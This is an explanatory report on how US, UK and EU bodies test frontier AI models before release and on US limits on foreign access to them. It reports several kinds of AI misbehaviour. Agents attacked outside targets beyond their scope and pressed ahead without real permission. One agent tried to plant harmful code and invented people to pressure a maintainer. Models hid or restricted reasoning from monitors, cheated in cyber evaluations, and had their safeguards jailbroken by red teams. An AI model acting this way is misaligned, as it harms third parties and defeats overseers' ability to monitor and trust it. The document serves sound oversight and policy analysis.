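An agreement gives a developer expertise that it would struggle to buy. The developer can hire good programmers and biologists, but hiring them won't give it access to secret files on how foreign armies attack networks or how terrorists have tried to make poisons. When government specialists use that knowledge to test a model, the company may learn that an answer it thought harmless is dangerous, even if the specialists cannot explain exactly why. Fenkell gave a similar reason for Scale's partnership, saying that his company knew how to build tests, while the government understood the risks and could bring the right people together.

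Companies also want a single government contact. Without one, a developer might have to explain the same model to the NSA, the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security, and protect its secrets at each agency. This benefit has probably shrunk since June, because the new framework gives other agencies important roles. OpenAI has still urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests it finds the centre useful.

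Companies also have self-interested reasons to sign. They can tell customers that the government has tested their models, and they can point to the voluntary system when politicians propose a compulsory one. American developers may want to support a centre whose instructions include resisting burdensome regulation abroad.

Signing has drawbacks too. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the new framework may face more probing questions about how they designed a model, what data they trained it on and what their own red teams found. They also have to trust several agencies to protect the answers.

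If a company finds these burdens too great, it can rely more on private evaluators, whose access it controls. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, told the Associated Press that this leaves the government's testers with an "unclear mission". Private auditors could take over some routine checks, but government testing would still be useful because private auditors normally can't test a model against classified knowledge.

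The most important decision a company keeps is whether to release its model. CAISI can report a serious problem, but the published terms do not authorize it to delay a launch or require a fix. To stop a release, officials would have to use another power, as the Commerce Department did in June. The published terms also set no minimum testing time, so a company could comply by handing over a model two days before launch.

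## Testing before release in the United Kingdom

UK AISI also tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements, and the developer decides whether to release them. It publishes much more of what it finds than CAISI now does. In 2026 it reported on models that could take over simulated company networks and on AI agents that targeted real people during one of its tests.

### GPT-6 Astra, from agreement to publication

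UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes much of the evaluation.

Testing before release starts with an agreement. De Zoete refers to "long-standing arrangements" with the major developers. The arrangements date from the Bletchley summit, and by May 2024 the AI Security Institute had tested a frontier model before its release. OpenAI and the institute do not appear to have published their terms, so it is unclear whether OpenAI must give the testers a minimum number of days or explain a refusal.

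The AI Security Institute then has to choose which models to test. In 2024 it said that it concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide. It admitted that this approach could miss other dangerous systems. Astra was an easy choice because OpenAI called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

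For Astra, the testers could read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. OpenAI also switched off the filters that normally block help with hacking. But in long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's interface is supposed to supply were missing. UK AISI had planned to use such summaries to monitor models during its cyber tests.

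OpenAI says only that UK AISI had "a limited amount of testing time", without giving the number of days. The private evaluator Apollo Research had three days, including two with fast access to a version with a visible chain of thought. Across the industry, outside testers get anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model and repeat the ones that go wrong.

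In one group of tests, testers examined whether people could supervise Astra by reading its reasoning. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra solved about half of the maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved about half of those that take 3.6 minutes. When testers told Astra to restrict what it wrote in its chain of thought, it complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning, and can control what it does write, is harder to catch if it misbehaves.

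UK AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitoring. It ran out of time to test Astra working as an agent, which would have been the most informative testing. It also warned that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training.

UK AISI also tested whether Astra would stay within its instructions. Astra had to solve a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. UK AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people rely on.

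Astra attacked outsiders without being asked to in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet. Explicitly ruling out internet use reduced this to 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission first, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

The main doubt is whether Astra believed any of this was real. It often considered whether it was in a simulation, and it sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulated environment. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only targets it has recognized as fake. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated and then attacked them. UK AISI was running further experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

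UK AISI also looked for signs that Astra would sabotage research on AI safety, and found none.

### What OpenAI changed and what each side published

OpenAI published a summary of the institute's findings, including their limitations, in its system card. It also launched Astra with a new system that monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools. OpenAI attributes its launch safeguards to its experience of running Astra internally, so it is unclear whether UK AISI's results changed anything before release.

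On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, the AI Security Institute published its own account, which reported that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than earlier OpenAI models. By contrast, OpenAI describes Astra in the card as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

OpenAI had evidence for this claim. In one of its tests, Sol attacked a planted, off-limits target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI's and UK AISI's results could both be correct, because OpenAI placed the off-limits target inside the exercise, while UK AISI's test appeared to offer a way onto the internet. OpenAI warned that a zero in its test did not prove that Astra would respect every boundary.

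Still, a reader of the card would have learned about the 60 attacks but not that earlier models attacked outsiders less often. This is a good argument for letting testers publish separately. A developer naturally designs tests around the failures it already knows about, and here the outside testers tried something else and got a different ranking.

According to the industry association techUK (2024), the institute planned from the start to keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It would publish only selected results, leaving out trade secrets and anything that could harm national security. It did not intend its evaluations to certify a model as safe or unsafe. It is unclear whether a developer can ask for changes to a draft.

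### The July incident

UK AISI based the Astra simulation on recent cases in which models attacked real open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. One of those cases happened during UK AISI's own testing. From 25 to 28 July 2026, some agents in a cyber test took "unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*.

The institute was comparing an old simulated network with a new one, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and as a trusted tester it could disable the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

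In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because a person was alert. The agents used an internet connection that the institute had given them. As Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out, they did not break out of their isolated test machines.

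Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs show that the behaviour is possible, but these percentages are a poor estimate of how common it is because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused.

UK AISI accepted much of the blame. Some of its prompts wrongly led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. The prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI, but nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. The institute had judged open access acceptable for weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its security team noticed strange traffic only on the fourth day and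 shut everything down within an hour.

The software developer Simon Willison described the episode more bluntly, writing that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off. That fairly describes the test's design. But bad prompts do not fully explain the agents' misbehavior, because some misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

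The institute has since promised to control internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It also plans an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Moving the whole test into a simulation, as the institute did for Astra, may be more useful, because nobody outside the laboratory can then get hurt.

### What ten runs can establish

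The institute often reports only ten runs per model on its simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, because a single run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With so few runs, it is easy to read too much into the results. A simulation in which other models supply the replies takes much less computing and is easy to repeat 500 times.

In one of these ranges, the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting to full control. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

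Anthropic later supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version had finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The success rate appears to have doubled in a month, but ten attempts are too few to be confident of that.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit reasonably well with an observed result. One common version, the Wilson interval, works well for small samples. If *p* is the observed share of successes, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96, the interval is:

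(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10 runs, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

| Model and test | Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 32-step attack, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, same attack, May | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated attack on outsiders, internet not mentioned | 60 of 499 | 9–15% |
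| GPT-6 Astra, same test, internet ruled out | 2 of 500 | 0.1–1.4% |

The two Mythos intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both versions could have the same success rate, such as 45%. In that case, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. If the results had been 15 of 50 and 30 of 50, the intervals would have been 19–44% and 46–72%, and the improvement would have been fairly clear. The two Astra results are so far apart, and the samples so large, that chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

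GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 according to the institute's May report. One additional success is too little evidence to conclude that GPT-5.5 had improved.

Some other evidence suggests that the newer Mythos really was better. It completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten runs are also plenty for some purposes. For example, one success is enough to show a minister that a model can take over a network of this kind.

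However, the network was an easy target. Nobody was defending it, and the model started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, and could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

The institute's shorter tasks, by contrast, are now too easy for the best models. Only six take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on tokens. UK AISI is building harder ranges with active defences, which should reveal more about the next generation of models.

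### Fixes and releases

The clearest evidence that UK AISI's findings lead to fixes comes from its work on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In September 2025 UK AISI described how it and CAISI had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. The lawyer Tom Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that both companies published their own accounts of this voluntary work. These accounts support UK AISI's, since the companies would be unlikely to credit government testers with finding weaknesses that did not exist.

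According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most forbidden requests, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The team still bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. The companies' own staff surely did most of the work of strengthening these safeguards. The institute's main contribution may be finding weaknesses in one model that help a developer protect the next before its release.

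There seems to be no public case of UK AISI stopping a release. The institute neither approves nor bans models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. OpenAI released Astra although the institute had found unrequested attacks and had not finished its tests.

According to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, Google has withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public over safety concerns, and UK AISI was testing it in October 2026. Google may be waiting partly for the results, but there is no sign that the institute asked it to withhold the model. That month, AI minister Narayan urged laboratories not to release systems they could not control, though he had no power to make them comply.

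### The argument over voluntary access

Supporters of the voluntary system think that testers get deeper access through trust than they would under a law. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A tester who knows how a filter works can look directly for its weak points. A law would have to specify in advance what companies must hand over, and a company that resented the law might provide nothing more.

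Sharing such details also carries risks for developers. A leak could help competitors copy a design or help criminals get around it, and a long evaluation takes up staff time and may delay a launch. Developers are more likely to accept this if they respect the testers' work. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which agreed to work with UK AISI in May 2026, told the BBC in October that Britain was "the best" at this kind of testing. In the same interview, he called for stronger safety rules and complained that milk is more heavily regulated than AI. At least one company in the voluntary system therefore does not see voluntary testing as a reason to avoid legislation.

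The claim about depth is hard to test because Britain has never had a compulsory system to compare with the voluntary one. The institute's access is also uneven. It has seen Astra's raw reasoning and unpublished details of safeguards, but New York Times reporting suggests that it learns little about how companies train their models.

Critics reply that a tester that companies can shut out will avoid conflict with them, because its staff know it has little purpose without models to test. Some of the institute's habits fit this criticism. It does not judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and it was careful not to present its main 2025 report as policy recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To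 Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In his letter to Parliament, De Zoete stressed that his staff were in "daily conversation" with the company.

The institute seems willing to criticize developers in its publications. Its incident report named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and described what they did in embarrassing detail. In July it reported cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations, and its September post on Astra contradicted one of OpenAI's main claims about a product less than a month old. Anthropic probably did not withhold Mythos 5.1 as punishment for the incident report, because nobody else outside the United States had the model either.

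This evidence is incomplete because outsiders cannot count the findings the institute chose not to publish. UK AISI also published its comparison of Astra with earlier OpenAI models only after the launch, too late to affect OpenAI's decision to release. The institute may simply have needed the extra weeks to finish the work. Its independence would be tested much more if it had a damaging result ready to publish the day before an important launch.

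The more practical weakness of voluntary access is that the developer decides how long testing lasts. Even a fearless UK AISI could run out of time to finish its tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and the model so often mentioned being tested. A law could guarantee a minimum testing period and a right to publish, and companies could still volunteer more. Supporters of voluntary access are right that a law cannot create trust, but that is a weak reason to let the developer set the testing period.

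A British law would still have to deal with models that companies develop abroad. Narayan told reporters that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long any access will last. A company could keep a model off the British market rather than submit it for testing, or the company's government could forbid it to share the model.

### What British legislation would change

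In October 2026, Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The amendments would cover attacks that use AI and "loss-of-control" risks, such as an agent that acts outside its instructions. Organisations would have to identify and report serious incidents and near misses, and officials could review the worst ones. The government is not proposing a guaranteed testing period.

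Under such a rule, a company might have to report an agent that tried to plant harmful code in somebody else's software, even if a maintainer stopped it. The rule would improve on relying on companies' goodwill and help the institute decide what to test next. Its effect largely depends on details the government has not settled, such as which organisations it covers and which models count as frontier models.

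The announced amendments cover incidents and the protection of essential services, but do not give UK AISI a right to examine models before release. Some politicians are pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to regulate American developers more strictly. The security company Palo Alto Networks has warned against heavy-handed rules that would make Britain less competitive. Unless ministers go further, developers will be able to refuse testing before launch, although they will have a legal duty to report incidents afterwards.

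## American limits on foreign access to new models in 2026

A developer that wants UK AISI to test a model may be unable to share it, because the American government can intervene. It intervened in June 2026 with an export control order against two Anthropic models. In September, news outlets reported that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before Britain did. Britain announced on 12 October that it had kept its early access, but the two governments do not appear to have published any terms.

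### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public. If a user asked Fable 5 about hacking, a different Anthropic model answered. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, which had about 200 member organisations, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026).

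Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. The letter required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

Sorting users by nationality would have been difficult, as a law firm explains in Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Many customers reach a model through their own software rather than through Anthropic's website. If an American bank had built Fable 5 into a program for its staff, Anthropic might have seen the bank's requests without knowing which came from a Canadian employee.

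The order is why Fable 5 became unavailable so soon after its launch. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the US government feared a jailbreak because, it said, a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It understood the technique to involve asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

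Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government does not appear to have published its evidence. The technique is riskier than it sounds, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. But programmers make the same request every day, and a safeguard that always refused it would make the model much less useful for defence.

Anthropic also said that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a peer claimed that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards, including some that could reveal how to make dangerous substances. The minister's reply did not address the claim, according to Westminster Brief. Anthropic and the peer could both be right, because a jailbreak can work on some dangerous requests but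 not most.

### A disputed legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal website Just Security. Mondaq calls the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

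Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the legal backing for Lutnick's order as "novel and uncertain". One rule he cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but his order applied equally to civilians in countries such as Canada. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

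It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if someone "releases" the technology itself. A Fable 5 user gets answers to questions but never sees the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The Commerce Department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

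The department could reply that a foreign company might ask the model a huge number of questions and train a rival model on its answers, a process called distillation. The essay finds a problem with this argument too. A skilled programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

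The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, probably before any judge had considered these questions. The order's weak legal basis made little practical difference, because Anthropic obeyed on the first day and a lawsuit would have taken much longer than the 18 days the order lasted.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick and other officials. When Lutnick lifted the order, he wrote that the company had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Neither side explained what, if anything, Anthropic had changed in the models.

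Lutnick also said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Although Executive Order 14409 did not require licences for new models, Fable 5 needed the government's approval to return to the market.

Mythos 5 at first returned only to vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). UK AISI did not wait long for access and was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, in the tests that led to its incident.

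In June 2026, the US administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to partners that officials had approved. OpenAI agreed, although no order required it to, and said that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default".

### Britain goes without Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only to approved American organisations. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI the model before launch, and that no developer had previously withheld a major model from it in this way, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American bodies received the model.

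In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more American and foreign partners access as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked the company to withhold the model, but they had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic Denied Britain Access to a New AI Model*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times's reporting. The Financial Times had already reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

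Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, wrote in September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete confirmed that "no organisations outside of the US" had access to Mythos 5.1 and said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

OpenAI released Astra two days after Mythos 5.1 came out, so Britain had not lost access to all new American models. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI was preparing to sell Astra widely with filters against hacking, while Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards and was meant for selected users. Another is that Anthropic had promised in June to work with the government on future models.

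Testing a model before release matters because developers can still change its safeguards at that stage, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected organisations got Mythos 5.1, so a late British test could still have been useful before any wider release.

### The request in September

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard.

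A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Mint reported that the official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and called it "our policy with every new frontier model".

The claim about every model is hard to check. American agencies may have finished reviewing Astra before UK AISI started testing it, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied. Bloomberg described the policy as a change. Politico's account, as other outlets relayed it, did not say when the White House made the request, so the request may explain the withholding of Mythos 5.1 or may have come later.

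The British government avoided criticising the White House. It said UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies, and that "these risks do not stop at national borders". British officials played down the likely effect. The report came at an awkward time for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had met Trump in New York two days earlier and was promoting UK AISI at the United Nations as a leader in AI safety.

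ITPro connected the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. It is unclear whether UK AISI had tested any of them by then. The British government often does not answer such questions. In a written answer in January, AI minister Kanishka Narayan refused to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute was testing.

### What Britain announced in October

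Narayan said on 12 October that Britain had worked with the American government and developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. He credited talks at the United Nations and at a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. UK AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The word "retain" is consistent with the government never having admitted to a wider loss of access. Bloomberg's report, which NDTV Profit carried, instead said the announcement reversed an American policy that had required prior White House approval.

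If Bloomberg is right, UK AISI no longer has to wait for an American review. But Narayan promised only access before release, which could mean the day before launch. He did not list the models Britain would get, set a minimum testing period or say whether American agencies would still go first.

The order of testing could matter a lot. Suppose American testers get a model the full 30 days before its release to trusted partners. UK AISI would also have 30 days if it could start at the same time, but only five if it had to wait for a 25-day review. Five days is probably too few to design new tests and repeat the ones that went wrong.

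Argon is also fairly weak evidence of a reversal because it comes from Google, and the reports of the September request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. An announcement from Narayan that UK AISI had Mythos 5.1 would have been stronger evidence.

In the two weeks after the speech, the AI Security Institute published posts on AI tools for biology and on why Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders in July, but it does not appear to have published results for Argon or Mythos 5.1. This doesn't show that it lacked access to them, since its account of Astra also appeared weeks after that model's launch.

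### Why a request can be enough

UK AISI's agreements are with developers, and the American government is not a party to them, so a developer can promise early access in good faith and still withdraw it when its own government objects.

| Model | What the American government did | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals | Tested both before release; Anthropic then switched them off for everyone |
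| GPT-5.6, June | Asked OpenAI to begin with approved partners | Running GPT-5.6 Sol by late July |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Discussed wider access with Anthropic; any request to withhold it is unconfirmed | None at release |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Reviewed it under the voluntary framework | Tested it before release |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | Held talks with Britain about access to new models | Testing it by 12 October |

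Companies have strong reasons to agree to a request from Washington. After June, OpenAI and Anthropic knew that the government was willing to take a product off the market within hours. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and was suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Officials in London had no power to punish a company for refusing UK AISI.

A request is also harder to challenge than an order. In June, Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's letter, lawyers examined the rules he cited and a customer went to court. The public knows about the September request mainly through unnamed officials, who gave no legal basis for it.

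If Washington asked a developer not to share a model with Britain, a binding contract or a British law might help Britain keep access, because the developer could reply that it had a legal duty to share the model. It would probably not help much against a formal export order, since the developer would have to break either American law or its obligation to Britain.

Some British politicians want to reduce this dependence. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to Britain's national AI institute, the Alan Turing Institute, warned in the June debate that restrictions on access "will happen again". He proposed training a British model for millions of pounds instead of billions. This might keep some public services running if American models became unavailable, but UK AISI would learn little from it about what Mythos 5.1 can do. The minister preferred to invest in British AI companies and hardware, hoping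 to gain bargaining power by developing technology that other countries need.

### Effects on other partners

The June order covered all foreign nationals, so Canadians, Australians and Japanese lost access to the two models. The European Commission objected at the time that security was a shared problem and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. In September Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5 but not to the newer Mythos 5.1. Japan's access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, was on hold by 24 June, probably because of the order.

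Narayan's October announcement concerned only Britain's institute. The American official's reason for going first would also apply to institutes in Japan, Canada and Australia. These have less experience testing frontier models and may find it harder to win an exception. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the British government said in April it would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. If UK AISI shares what it learns, those countries could benefit from its access, though they would still depend on Britain keeping it.

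### Whether American agencies should go first

The American argument for limiting access is clearest for a model that is good at hacking. If the model can find a flaw in the software that runs American power stations, officials want to repair the flaw before more people can use the model. Each additional tester is also another place from which the model or its findings could leak. UK AISI's failure in July to keep its agents from targeting outsiders lends some support to this concern.

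However, American agencies can repair their systems while UK AISI tests a model. UK AISI mainly studies a model's abilities and safeguards and does not give the model to thousands of businesses. The risk of a leak could justify strict rules on how its staff use the model, but it is a weaker reason to delay their access.

Allied governments also have urgent reasons to test models early. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and attackers can target both. In April, after UK AISI tested Mythos, ministers used its findings to warn companies that the model was much better at cyberattacks than any the institute had assessed before. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* also said that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months. Without access, ministers would have had to rely on what Anthropic or the American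 government chose to tell them.

The United States also benefits from foreign testing, since UK AISI found behaviour in Astra that OpenAI's own test had missed. Other countries could not rely on American agencies to tell them about such a problem, because those agencies no longer publish their assessments.

A short American head start is reasonable before a developer gives a powerful hacking model to many foreign organisations. The case for delaying UK AISI's access is much weaker, especially without a published time limit. If the White House still wants to go first, it could promise to finish within a fixed number of days and leave Britain enough time to test before release.

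## Legal duties towards the European Union's AI Office

The European Union (EU) AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to hand over documents and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to fine companies that don't comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. It does not appear to have fined a developer since, or to have used its power to demand access to a model.

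### What a provider owes

The Act places these duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, and those whose models carry "systemic risk" have more. Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

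| Duty | Article | What the provider of a model with systemic risk does |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | 52 | Tells the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will |
| Documents | 53 and 91 | Keeps technical documentation and hands it over on request, with any other information needed to check compliance |
| Risk assessment | 55 | Evaluates the model, including by red teaming, reduces the risks and protects the model from theft |
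| Incident reports | 55 | Reports serious incidents and possible fixes "without undue delay" |
| Access | 92 | Lets the Commission or its experts evaluate the model |

A company usually plans its computing budget before it trains a model, so the notification may reach the AI Office months before launch. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control among the risks the company must assess.

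It is not always clear which incidents a provider must report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI agent breaks into a software company, copies some files and leaves, the provider could argue that none of these has happened.

### The code of practice

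The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills some of these gaps. Signing is voluntary, but companies have to meet the Act's duties either way. Until Europe has formal technical standards, Article 55 allows a provider to rely on the code to show that it complies. A provider that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

A signatory to the safety and security chapter sends the AI Office a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. It also sends a report on each new model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model and the tests the company ran, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

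The code also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident. A signatory has two days if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day rule explicitly covers cyberattacks, so a signatory would find it harder to argue that a break-in by its agent was not reportable.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

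Meta's refusal made the AI Office's work harder, because officials have to judge its methods separately instead of comparing them with an agreed list.

### Powers and fines since August 2026

The Act's duties applied to providers of general-purpose models before August 2026, but the Commission could not enforce them until then. It can now demand information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, and require a provider under Article 93 to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

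Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For smaller companies the limit is €15 million, which is 15% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so the fine could be much lower than the maximum.

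The maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover cited in some news reports applies to banned uses of AI, not to breaches of model providers' duties.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Under Japan's current law, officials who get no answer can only give advice.

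Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), access to a model can mean using it through its programming interface, reading its source code, or examining its weights and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can see, and more. The provider may not add technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

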